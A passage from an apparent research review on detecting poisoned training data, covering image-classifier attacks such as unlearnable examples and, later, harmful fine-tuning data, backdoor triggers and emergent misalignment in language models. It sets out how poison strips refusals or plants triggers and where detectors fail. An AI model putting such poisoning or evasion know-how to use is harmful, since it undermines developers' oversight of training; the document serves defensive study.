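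In a BadNets attack that poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence found 99.1% of the poison with a precision of 17.6%. The influence function it builds on found 67.1% with a precision of 2.8%. Against Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that leaves the labels correct, Delta-Influence found only 19.4% of the poison, but the attack never succeeded when Li and colleagues retrained without the flagged samples. It always succeeded when they instead removed the other 80.6% of the poison.

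A developer facing untargeted poison could start from any misclassified validation image. But that image contains no trigger to disrupt, so there is little reason to expect the poisoned samples' influence to collapse. Li and colleagues present the method as a remedy for targeted poisoning and do not test it on untargeted attacks.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, don't need to know in advance which test input an attack targets. They search a set of test inputs for any that an unusual number of training samples influence very strongly. An attacker who can add only a few samples needs each one to have a strong influence on the target, so the target stands out. Untargeted poison spreads its effect over many training samples and many test inputs, so no single input has to look unusual. *TraceGuard* (2026), which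 filters poisoned image-text pairs, also relies on many poisoned samples sharing a property that pushes the model towards one target behaviour.

*Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of this problem. It tested TeCo, a backdoor detector, on datasets that mixed clean images with unlearnable examples. TeCo looks for inconsistencies in how easily different kinds of image corruption change the model's prediction. On CIFAR-10 it classified 50.4% of the samples correctly, about the same as random guessing. Yu and colleagues suggest that TeCo fails because unlearnable examples, unlike backdoor triggers, don't have to switch the prediction from one class to another. Detectors that rely on a learned trigger in other ways, such as RPP, probably face the same problem. In Lin and colleagues' checkpoint test, RPP found more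 poison as the backdoor formed.

In principle, contribution scores should still suit untargeted poison better than backdoors. They measure a sample's effect on a whole validation set, and an untargeted attacker wants to make the model perform poorly on ordinary inputs.

### Can poisoned data stop a run from converging?

There is little evidence that untargeted poison can stop a network from converging. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, networks converged even on completely random labels. Networks also fit most unlearnable examples unusually fast. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, and on nearly 85% of them the training loss fell to 0.5 within ten epochs.

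Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, report that a few important parameters fail to converge when a model is trained on unlearnable examples. They trained a single-layer classifier on 5,000 artificial samples and a small network on MNIST, then plotted the path of the parameters. With poisoned data, the parameters first approached the optimum and then drifted away. The evidence is two-dimensional plots of small models. The training loss could also still level off normally, since a model can fit its poisoned data perfectly with parameters that are bad for clean images.

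Attackers can prevent convergence more easily if they can tamper with the model itself. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train copies of a model on their own data, and a server combines the copies. *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) simulated clients that poisoned no training samples but reversed the sign of their weights before sending them to the server. When 40% of the clients did this and the server combined the copies by taking medians, the shared model did not converge in 100 rounds.

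A developer could still use the modified influence functions in a disrupted run because they don't require convergence, though they estimate only small changes around the current parameters. The objection in step 2 therefore applies to the classical formula, not to late detection in general.

### Poison that the model has already fitted

A classifier with two classes gives some probability $p$ to a sample's label. The loss is $\ell = -\log p$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output has size

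$$1 - p = 1 - e^{-\ell}$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd proved that, for a broad family of loss functions, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient if the model has a single output. For example, a loss of 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.39, and a loss of 0.001 gives a gradient of about 0.001. Methods such as TracIn and influence functions multiply by this gradient, so they rank confidently learned samples as unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this effect the low-loss penalty.

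The proof doesn't fully cover models with several classes. Suppose a model gives one image a probability of 0.50 for its label and 0.50 for one other class. It gives a second image 0.48 for its label and 0.26 for each of two other classes. The second image has the higher loss (0.73 against 0.69) but the smaller output gradient (0.64 against 0.71). The proof also covers only the gradient with respect to the output, while a sample's full gradient depends on how strongly the parameters affect that output too. But the output gradient still shrinks to zero as the probability of the label approaches 1, however many classes there are.

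To measure the penalty, Hammoudeh and Lowd built a deliberately easy test. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane" to the training data. The networks learned to classify every new zero as an aeroplane, so the 150 added zeros had a strong influence. The typical loss on these zeros was often several orders of magnitude lower than the loss on many photographs, during training and at the end.

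The researchers then asked each method which training images were most responsible for the classification of a new zero. They also tried a correction, called renormalisation, that rescales every gradient to length 1. For the checkpoint version of TracIn, the corrected score is

$$\text{score}(z, v) = \sum_t \eta_t \, \frac{g_z^{(t)}}{\|g_z^{(t)}\|} \cdot \frac{g_v^{(t)}}{\|g_v^{(t)}\|}$$

Each term now depends only on the directions of the two gradients, not their sizes. Suppose the gradient of the new zero is (1, 0), the gradient of a planted zero is (0.001, 0), and the gradient of an unrelated photograph is (0.5, 2). The ordinary dot products with the new zero's gradient are 0.001 for the planted zero and 0.5 for the photograph, so the photograph seems 500 times as influential. After rescaling, the planted zero gets 1 and the photograph gets 0.24.

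The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all detection rates. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.015 here.

| Method | Parameters it uses | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Final model | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| Representer point (last layer only) | Final model | 0.030 | 0.778 |
| TracIn | Steps that used the sample | 0.140 | 0.617 |
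| TracIn, checkpoint version | Checkpoints from the whole run | 0.309 | 0.977 |

Without rescaling, the two methods that use only the final model did little better than chance. The methods that follow training did better because they include moments when the planted images still had a high loss, which supports step 3. However, rescaling raised one of the final-model methods to 0.778, so the direction of a fitted sample's gradient can still contain useful information after convergence.

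These results come from a test with a known victim. For untargeted poison, a developer would have to compare each sample's gradient with that of a whole validation set. Rescaling would also enlarge the tiny gradients of clean samples that the model has already fitted. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test whether gradient direction would still separate clean samples from poisoned ones.

Fitted poison is only one kind of untargeted harm. Xu and Wu found more flipped labels with scores from the last epoch of their convolutional network than with scores from the first. Networks fit wrong labels late in training, so the gradients of mislabeled samples can stay large for much of the run.

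### When the validation loss comes from a damaged model

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed how damaged a converged model can be. They altered every training image, trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, and recorded test accuracy throughout. Some poisons used error-minimising noise, which makes an image very easy for the network to fit without learning much of its content. Others used error-maximising noise, which an attacker optimises to make a trained network misclassify the image. The simplest added the same random blocks of colour to every image in a class.

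| Poison | Highest test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of colour, 4 per image | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 33.2% | 19.2% |
| Error-maximising noise, 100 optimisation steps | 45.0% | 11.6% |
| Error-maximising noise, 250 optimisation steps | 57.3% | 8.2% |
| Blocks of colour, 1,024 per image | 66.6% | 11.6% |
| Error-maximising noise, 10 optimisation steps | 83.4% | 61.8% |

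With 250 optimisation steps, accuracy peaked at epoch 8 and then fell below the 10% expected from guessing. A validation gradient from the end of that run indicates how to improve a model that gets almost everything wrong. It could still be informative, because a high validation loss usually produces large gradients, but a sample that did its damage at epoch 20 may have almost no effect at epoch 100. None of these experiments measured how the damage changes the ranking of samples, so that part of step 4 is only plausible.

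The same run also suggests that a detector can be applied too early. The contribution scores in a batch add up to the fall in validation loss. If the validation loss was falling while accuracy rose during the first eight epochs, the poisoned samples must have had positive scores on average, and a detector that stopped at epoch 8 would have rated the average poisoned sample as helpful. Ye and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their small models, which approached the optimum before drifting away from it.

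Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' main finding was that the sooner a network fits a poison, the lower its peak test accuracy during training tends to be. They measured speed by the epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5, and showed the relationship in a plot without a correlation coefficient. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy can recover much of the lost accuracy when the network learns the poison slowly, but no checkpoint trained on the four-block poison exceeded 24.5% accuracy.

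The experiment could not test whether fast learning identifies individual poisoned samples, because every image was poisoned. That test requires a mixture of clean and poisoned data.

### Iterative filtering

Yu and colleagues began by mixing equal numbers of clean images and unlearnable examples. They trained a network on a random half of the data and tested it on the other half. With two of the attacks, accuracy on the unseen poisoned images approached 100% within a few epochs, while accuracy on the clean ones rose slowly. The poisoned images share patterns that predict their labels, so a network that has learned these patterns from one half recognises them in the other.

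Iterative filtering uses this difference to sort the data. For a dataset with ten classes, it works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into two halves. Train a new network with 20 output classes on one half, and stop early.
2. Test the network on the other half. If it misclassifies an image, presume that the image is clean and move its label to a matching extra class, so that "bird" becomes "clean bird".
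3. Repeat with a new split and a new network. The relabelled images now teach the network to put clean images in the extra classes, which widens the gap between clean and poisoned images.
4. Once, after several rounds, train a network on only the images that still have their original labels. Use it to retrieve poisoned images that earlier rounds wrongly set aside.
5. Stop when a round relabels no more than 2% of the dataset. Flag every image that still has its original label.

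The method uses learning speed as its signal, measured on images outside the half of the data currently used for training. It needs no trusted samples and does not calculate contribution scores.

Yu and colleagues tested five attacks on CIFAR-10, with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the images poisoned. The paper defines its two error rates as a share of the clean images and a share of the poisoned images, but the reported rates match the reported accuracy only if they are the share of flagged images that are clean and the share of unflagged images that are poisoned. The next table uses the second pair of definitions to convert these error rates into approximate detection rates, with false positive rates in brackets.

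| Attack | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 18% (<1%) | 72% (<1%) | 97% (6%) | >99% (9%) |
| One-pixel shortcut | 58% (<1%) | 83% (<1%) | 94% (3%) | 95% (<1%) |
| Synthetic linear patterns | 7% (3%) | 52% (1%) | 94% (6%) | 98% (13%) |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 2% (1%) | 58% (2%) | 93% (26%) | 98% (38%) |
| Autoregressive noise | 2% (2%) | <1% (<1%) | 2% (<1%) | 98% (82%) |

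Most attacks are much easier to detect when a larger share of the data is poisoned. When the training half contains few poisoned images, the network learns their patterns less well and misclassifies more poisoned images, so the filter treats them as clean. Yu and colleagues argue that these misses matter less because a small share of poison hardly affects test accuracy.

The method fails against autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's alteration depends on its neighbours. Simple models cannot separate these patterns by class, so networks have no equally easy shortcut to learn. The high detection rate at 80% is misleading because the filter also flags about 82% of the clean images.

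Detection also depends on the dataset, not only on the share of poison. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and 20% poison, the same conversion gives detection rates between 62% and 94% for the three attacks tested, with false positive rates of 5% to 7%. On CIFAR-100, which also has 100 classes but much smaller images, the detection rates are 1% to 17%.

Yu and colleagues compared an early window with longer training by repeating the CIFAR-10 tests for two attacks without early stopping. The figures are the shares of all images that the method classified correctly.

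| Attack | Share poisoned | With early stopping | Without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 40% | 88.9% | 96.5% |
| | 60% | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| | 80% | 98.1% | 90.5% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 40% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| | 60% | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| | 80% | 96.0% | 93.2% |

Stopping early improved accuracy by about three to eight points when most of the data was poisoned, but lowered it when 40% was poisoned. A network that trains longer has more time to learn the content of clean images, so it misclassifies fewer of them and the filter sets fewer aside. With less poison, however, the network may need the extra time to learn the attacker's patterns. The right moment to stop depends on the share of poison, which the developer doesn't know.

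Early stopping also reduces the computation in each round. But every round trains a new network on half of the data, and the paper reports no running times, so it is unclear whether the whole procedure takes less computation than an ordinary training run. Like HARVEY, the procedure uses an early signal but does not necessarily avoid most of the training computation.

Developers can also clean flagged images instead of deleting them. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, networks averaged 87.5% test accuracy across the five attacks. When Yu and colleagues cleaned only the flagged images with a diffusion model, which removes the added noise and redraws the picture, accuracy rose to 90.6%. Cleaning every image reduced accuracy to 85.9%, below the original 87.5%, mainly because the method worked badly for the one-pixel attack.

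Researchers have since proposed other detectors for unlearnable examples. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) lists an edge pixel detector and a method based on dataset watermarking, both from 2025. It also lists detection by linear separability, which relies on very simple models being able to fit many unlearnable examples. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that linear models with added noise detected most of the attacks it tested and two-layer networks detected all of them. Unlike iterative filtering, which checks individual images, these tests check whole datasets.

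### Would a contribution score find unlearnable examples?

A limited literature search found no study that tests whether per-sample contribution scores from early in training can detect untargeted poison with correct labels, so there is no detection rate, false positive rate or overhead to report. The nearest test, by Xu and Wu, used the cruder attack of flipping labels at random. Scores from the first epoch identified most of the flipped labels.

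Experiments on partly poisoned datasets give a reason to doubt that the scores would work as well on unlearnable examples, because the altered images seem to neither help nor harm accuracy much. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) found that, with its own attack, models trained on a mix of clean and altered images had nearly the same accuracy as models trained on the clean images alone for most mixing ratios. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that adding altered images generally raised accuracy slightly, although its own attack lowered it slightly when 10% to 30% of the data was altered. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) found that an attack's effect drops quickly once some of the data is clean.

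If the model learns almost nothing from an altered image, the image's contribution score should be close to zero, not clearly negative. An example is a model with two weights, one for an ordinary feature of birds and one for the attacker's pattern. A clean bird has feature values (1, 0), and an altered bird has (1, 3). The validation image is another clean bird. In this model, a sample's gradient is $-(1-p)$ times its feature values, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the sample's label.

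Both weights start at zero, so $p$ is 0.5 for every image. The gradients are (−0.5, 0) for the clean bird and the validation bird, and (−0.5, −1.5) for the altered bird. At a learning rate of 1, both training images have a score of 0.25. One step on the altered bird moves the weights to (0.5, 1.5).

| | Score before the step | Probability of "bird" after it | Score after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bird | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.143 |
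| Altered bird | 0.25 | 0.993 | 0.003 |

The altered bird's score falls almost to zero after one step because the model can already classify the image correctly from the pattern. The score never becomes negative, so a detector that flags negative scores would miss it. A detector that flags scores near zero would also flag clean images that the model has learned well. The altered bird's score differs only in falling sooner, which a developer could see with less computation by recording the image's loss.

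In a real network, the same parameters process the ordinary features and the attacker's pattern, so learning the pattern can damage what the network has already learned. This probably happened in the run whose accuracy fell from 57.3% to 8.2%, where at least some updates must have made the model worse. Contribution scores could become negative during such updates, but an experiment would have to compare several early training windows to show whether this happens before the gradients fade.

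### Scoring clients instead of samples

FedSV comes closest to testing contribution scores against untargeted attacks. It scores each client in federated learning after every round, using the Shapley value:

1. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data for several epochs and sends the result to the server.
2. The server estimates each client's Shapley value by combining the clients' models in random orders and measuring accuracy on test data. To reduce noise, it repeats every order in reverse.
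3. It combines this estimate with the client's scores from earlier rounds.
4. It tests whether the scores form one cluster or two. If there are two, only the clients with higher scores contribute to the next version of the model.

Otmani and colleagues simulated 20 clients learning to recognise MNIST digits, each with examples of only three of the ten digits. This makes detection harder because an honest client that has never seen most of the digits may look harmful. The malicious clients reversed the sign of their weights, which ruins a model without changing the size of any weight.

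The scores of honest and malicious clients separated early in the 100 rounds. In 20 simulations for each setting, the final accuracy stayed close to that of training without an attack, even when half of the clients were malicious. With that many attackers, Multi-Krum, a rival defence that selects models close to one another, failed even when given their number. The researchers say the optimizer they used makes late detection harder because updates shrink over time, which is a practical reason to score early. However, they present the separation as a plot and report no detection rate, false positive rate or running time.

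Clients are easier to score than individual samples for several reasons. A client's model reflects several epochs of training on thousands of images, so much of the noise from individual images averages out. A server can also test 20 clients in many different groups, which would be impossible for 50,000 samples. Finally, a client that reverses its weights sends a plainly bad model, whereas an unlearnable example produces an ordinary update that teaches the model the wrong thing. FedSV's results therefore support scoring contributions early, but they do not show how well this would work for individual samples.

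Malicious clients can show the opposite convergence pattern from poisoned samples. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (2021) reports that honest participants converged faster than attackers, whose convergence tended to slow down. However, networks fit unlearnable examples faster than clean ones, so a rule that treats slow convergence as suspicious would miss these examples.

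### When there is no clean majority

Detectors that compare samples with one another depend on the balance of clean and poisoned data. Deep k-NN, a backdoor defence in Yu and colleagues' comparison, checks whether a sample's internal representation resembles those of other samples with the same label. With error-minimising noise, it classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when 60% were poisoned, but only 43.2% when 80% were. Once poisoned images dominate, a clean image has mostly poisoned neighbours and may look unusual itself.

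Iterative filtering can work even when most of the data is poisoned, because it selects samples that are learned quickly rather than samples that are rare. It still needs some clean images for comparison. If every image is altered, as in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiments, the network may learn them all quickly. Unlearnable examples also do the most damage in this case, when detectors of this kind have no clean images to use.

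Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that any effective attack can be detected, under their definition of poisoning. But their argument concerns statistical differences between a clean dataset and a poisoned one. It doesn't show that a developer with only the poisoned dataset can identify the responsible samples, or can do so early in training.

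Contribution scores don't require most of the training data to be clean, because they measure each sample against a trusted validation set. Even if 90% of the training data were poisoned, the validation gradient would still come from clean images. But the scores can only detect harm that affects the loss on that validation set.

*MetaPoison* (2020) shows that validation loss can completely miss an attack that it doesn't measure. The paper trained 72 networks at each of three poisoning levels (none, 0.5% and 5% of the data), using poison meant to change the classification of one chosen image. The training and validation curves looked the same at all three levels, and only the loss on the chosen image differed. That loss, which is negative when the attack has succeeded, rose to around 12 without poison and fell to around −6 with 5% poison.

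Untargeted poison can also harm performance on some tasks but not others. Ye and colleagues found that existing unlearnable examples did little damage to models trained on several visual tasks at once, including dividing an image into regions. Validation loss on one of those tasks could therefore fail to reveal poison that would ruin a classifier. Averaging the loss over a whole validation set can also hide damage to part of the data. If an attacker alters only the bird images in a ten-class dataset, nine tenths of a balanced validation set may show almost no effect, so a developer would need to calculate the scores separately for each class.

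## Experiments with harmful fine-tuning data in language models

A language model that usually refuses dangerous requests can stop refusing them after fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 4,750 ordinary instructions and 250 harmful examples. The models then gave harmful responses to at least 99% of new harmful requests, compared with between 0.5% and 11.4% after fine-tuning on clean data.

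A network learns a wrong label late, such as "dog" on a picture of a bird, because it conflicts with the correctly labelled birds in the training data. An answer that helps with a crime doesn't conflict with ordinary instructions about recipes or grammar, so there is less reason to expect a model to fit harmful examples late.

### What "early" means when training lasts one epoch

Image classifiers often train for 100 epochs or more, while fine-tuning a language model may take one to four. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained on 5,900 examples for one epoch in batches of 16, or about 369 steps. After the first tenth of that run, about 37 steps, the model has been trained on only about 590 of the examples.

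This rules out most learning-speed signals. The area under the margin, for example, averages a sample's margins over many epochs, but here each sample would have only one margin. A single loss value seems a poor substitute, since Paulo and colleagues found that an example's loss didn't predict its influence well.

Contribution scores computed during the run can come too late to prevent harm. The software scores a sample at the step that uses it, and in a one-epoch run the sample directly affects the model only at that step. To prevent the harm, the software would have to score the sample before the update and leave it out, or return to an earlier checkpoint. The checkpoint version of TracIn can instead score the whole dataset at one early checkpoint, including samples not yet used for training. In fine-tuning, that checkpoint could be the pretrained model itself, because its gradients already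 reflect what it learned in pretraining.

Most of these experiments measure each sample's influence on unsafe text rather than on a clean validation set, so they flag the samples with the highest scores. The unsafe text, called the query or target, can be a set of known harmful examples or some of the fine-tuned model's outputs. A developer can collect known examples in advance, but has to wait for the model to produce harmful outputs.

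### Why short responses have large gradients

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token in a response has its own loss. Training software commonly averages these losses. If a response has $T$ tokens with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_T$, its gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

Suppose a response has $T$ tokens, whose gradients all have length $c$ and point in unrelated directions. The token gradients partly cancel out, so their sum has a length of about $c\sqrt{T}$. The response's gradient is their average, which has a length of about $c/\sqrt{T}$. This is $c/2$ for a response of 4 tokens and $c/10$ for one of 100 tokens. Real token gradients are not completely unrelated, but Li and colleagues also found that shorter responses tend to have larger gradients, with very large gradients for some of the shortest.

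The dot product in a contribution score grows with the length of the sample's gradient. If the query gradient has length 1, a short harmless answer with a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.2 with the query scores 1.0, while a long harmful answer with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.7 scores 0.7. The harmless answer therefore looks more suspicious. Cosine similarity, which amounts to Hammoudeh and Lowd's rescaling, ranks the harmful answer higher.

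However, this correction also removes real differences in how far samples move the parameters. If the software averages the loss within each response, a short answer does move them further, and the dot product measures this correctly. A cosine doesn't estimate how much a sample changed the loss, and the cosines in a batch don't add up to the batch's total effect, so cosines are better suited to ranking samples than to dividing a training step's effect among them.

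Li and colleagues compared plain TracIn with a version that normalises the gradient layer by layer, and with LESS, which uses cosine similarity and Adam's running averages. They tested the methods on the harmful requests and on a set of 1,000 examples, 100 of which gave the chemical symbol for sodium instead of the correct one for silver. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score about 0.05 on the harmful requests and 0.10 on the wrong symbols.

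| Model | Harmful data: TracIn | Normalised | LESS | Wrong symbol: TracIn | Normalised | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.117 | 0.332 | 0.591 | 0.550 | 0.354 | 0.250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.261 | 0.561 | 0.728 | 0.702 | 0.471 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.172 | 0.592 | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.344 | 0.305 |

The corrections helped find harmful data but made it harder to find the wrong symbols. Response length may explain both results. The paper's examples of wrong-symbol answers are single sentences, so a bias towards short responses could have helped plain TracIn find them. If so, plain TracIn's better scores on that task don't show that it measures influence more accurately.

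### Comparing internal representations

Li and colleagues' own method, RepT, avoids the length problem by looking at only two positions in each example. It runs after fine-tuning, once someone has seen the model give a harmful response:

1. Choose a layer of the fine-tuned model, usually the one whose internal representation differs most from that of the layer before it. If no layer stands out, use the last one.
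2. For each training example, record the representation at the last token of the prompt. This summarises what the user asked.
3. Record the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response. This indicates how the representation should change to start that response.
4. Join the two lists of numbers and compare them, using cosine similarity, with the same lists for the harmful response.

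The mixture contained 250 harmful examples, so precision among the 250 examples a method ranked highest equals its detection rate. By this measure, RepT reached 98.8% on Llama 2, 96.6% on Qwen 2.5 and 99.2% on Llama 3, while LESS, the best competing method, reached 24% to 29%. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 98.5% of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS.

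The size of RepT's lead over other methods is uncertain. In the main results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 42.5% of the 100 examples ranked highest by LESS were harmful, but the comparison of model sizes reports 85.1% for what seems to be the same test. RepT scored more than 99% both times.

The harmful examples may also have been easy to recognise by topic. The first half of RepT's list depends only on the prompt, so requests for help with crimes will resemble each other whatever the answer. The ordinary instructions came from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset, so topic could have separated most of them from the harmful examples. A harder test would include harmful requests with safe refusals. A refusal and a harmful answer to the same request have identical prompt representations, so RepT could distinguish them only by the gradient at the first response token.

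RepT was slightly more accurate with 250 backdoored examples among 5,000, where the trigger was the prefix "TY". None of the gradient-based methods did much better than chance on this data. But the test prompts also contained the trigger, so a developer would already need an example that activates the backdoor.

### Finding unsafe examples among safe refusals

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) included refusals in the training data. They made two datasets by adding examples to 41,573 ordinary conversations. One had 97 unsafe examples and 127 safe responses to unsafe prompts, and the other had 65 and 121. They report an unsafe share below 0.025%, but these counts give 0.23% and 0.16%. They trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B for four epochs, then scored the data at the last checkpoint.

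The first approach used the model's unsafe responses as the query. This worked poorly for long responses because most tokens in a harmful answer are neutral. Unsafe tokens have stronger gradients, but the total gradient still mostly reflects ordinary language. The later version of this work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, tries to remove the neutral tokens' contribution from both the training examples and the targets.

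The 2025 version instead uses a query of known unsafe examples:

1. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, screens the whole training set and returns fewer than 200 candidates.
2. People check the candidates and keep those that are really unsafe.
3. The software averages the gradients of these examples and compares every training sample with the result, using cosine similarity and a correction for Adam.
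4. The developer removes the highest-ranked samples and trains again.

Pan and colleagues report that the method beat the best competing detector by up to 7.5% in area under the precision-recall curve, and that models retrained on the filtered data were safer. The competing detectors were OpenAI's moderation service, two safety classifiers, and GradSafe, which examines gradients in the parameters most relevant to safety. The gain is modest, given that the method starts from one of those classifiers and adds human checking. The safety tests were also small, with 30 prompts for one dataset and 20 for the other, so one changed answer moves the result by three to five percentage points.

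In a second test, on gender bias, the advantage rose to 44.1%. The model's outputs in this test were short enough to use directly as the query. General safety classifiers check for fixed categories of harmful content, which may not cover a biased assumption about a nurse or an engineer.

### When a simple baseline is enough

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing attribution with simpler methods. Its safety task hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and supplies other unsafe examples as the query. In a harder version, the clean data also includes safe refusals to toxic prompts.

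The attribution methods in this task include plain gradient dot products, gradient cosines, LESS and two approximations of influence functions. One baseline compares the model's internal representations of two texts without computing gradients. Another kind of baseline is a language model trained as a safety classifier, which needs no access to the model under test. BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query, is a baseline elsewhere in the benchmark but not in this task.

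No method was best on every task, and in some applications the simple baselines matched or beat attribution. The attribution methods also did substantially worse when the data contained safe refusals. This suggests that part of their success without them came from recognising the subject or style of the harmful examples, which a classifier can also do. High scores on data without refusals, such as RepT's, are therefore weaker evidence for attribution than they appear.

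A simple method also worked best on a different kind of harmful data. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a test on a mix of benign data and examples known to make models broadly misaligned. The best detector was a language model that judged each example directly. The second best was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal representations.

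Safety classifiers are suited to detecting examples whose harm is visible in the text, but they can't predict which of two harmful examples will do more damage.

### Which bad advice does the most harm

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on wrong career advice may express hostile views about humans or give dangerous medical advice. Paulo and colleagues used attribution to find out whether some examples of bad advice contribute more to this effect than others.

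In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and had a second model rate every answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). About 45% of the answers scored below 3, the threshold for counting as misaligned.

The researchers built the query from these answers' gradients, weighting each one by the answer's rating minus the average rating for that question. For example, four answers rated 9, 9, 9 and 1 average 7, so their weights would be 2, 2, 2 and −6. Because good and bad answers get weights of opposite sign, whatever they share, such as being written in English, tends to cancel out. The researchers then compared the query with each training example's gradient at the last checkpoint, using both cosine similarity and EK-FAC, an approximation of influence functions.

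To test the ranking, they removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each selection.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random fifth | Barely changed |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to the classifier WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

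Removing the fifth of examples with the highest influence scores lowered misalignment by about five points more than removing random examples, which is clear evidence that the scores contain information about harm. But two out of five of the model's answers were still misaligned, so removing those examples did not fix the problem.

Training the model on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced roughly the same misalignment rate as training on all of them. Removing the top fifth still left 4,720 pieces of bad advice. The choice of examples mattered more in small datasets, where one selection of 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another only 20%. When the researchers repeated examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the top 1%, 59 examples, produced most of the effect. An early detector that missed a few dozen influential examples might therefore prevent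 little of the damage.

Every example in these datasets was harmful, so the removal test only measured how well the scores rank harm. To test how well they separate harmful from clean data, Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice. The WildGuard classifier had an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC, although filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. The classifier is the better choice for a developer who wants to find all the bad advice. Attribution is more useful for deciding which examples matter most, or for finding harm that a classifier doesn't recognise.

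In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also removed the most and least influential examples, using Qwen 2.5 7B and four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. In many settings, approximations that need less compute worked about as well as influence functions. Similarly, in the OLMo experiments, cosine similarity was only slightly worse than EK-FAC. This is useful for early detection because cosine similarity needs no Hessian and can use gradients from any checkpoint.

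Scores from a model that has already gone wrong may be less useful for filtering another model's training data. Paulo and colleagues tried this with several model families and found that filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores was generally less effective than using OLMo's own. On the career and educational advice, the rankings from different models were sometimes negatively correlated.

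### Screening the data before fine-tuning starts

GradSentry, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, scores samples before fine-tuning starts and needs no query. It looks for backdoors by examining the shape of each sample's gradient in the output layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a probability for every possible next token. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, this gradient is

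$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^{\top}$$

where $t$ is the position in the text. Each term has the same form as the last-layer gradient in Peng and colleagues' method, with the correct next token as the label, and is a table of numbers with a single direction. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the main directions of the total and gives the strength of each.

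GradSentry takes the 16 strongest values, divides them by their sum to get shares $s_1, \dots, s_{16}$, and calculates their entropy:

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} s_j \log s_j$$

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. For example, with four directions and $\log 4$ in the formula, shares of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% would give 0.31, while shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would give 0.92. GradSentry flags scores above a cutoff, which it sets at the low point between two peaks in the distribution, or at 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

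Zhao and colleagues argue that a backdoored sample has a more spread-out gradient because it has to teach the link between trigger and response as well as the ordinary task. They tested their detector, GradSentry, against four attacks on Llama 2 7B, using four question-answering datasets with 10% of the samples poisoned. GradSentry detected all the poisoned samples in all 16 combinations, and attack success rates, which had ranged from 50% to 99.5%, fell to zero. The F1 score was at least 0.97 on three of the datasets, but only 0.70 to 0.73 on WebQA, because 42% to 46% of the samples flagged there were clean.

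GradSentry also found all the poisoned samples when they made up anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data. When more than half the data was poisoned, its average F1 score was 0.988, while two competing methods that group samples by similarity scored 0.50 or less. GradSentry scores each sample separately, so it doesn't depend on most of the data being clean.

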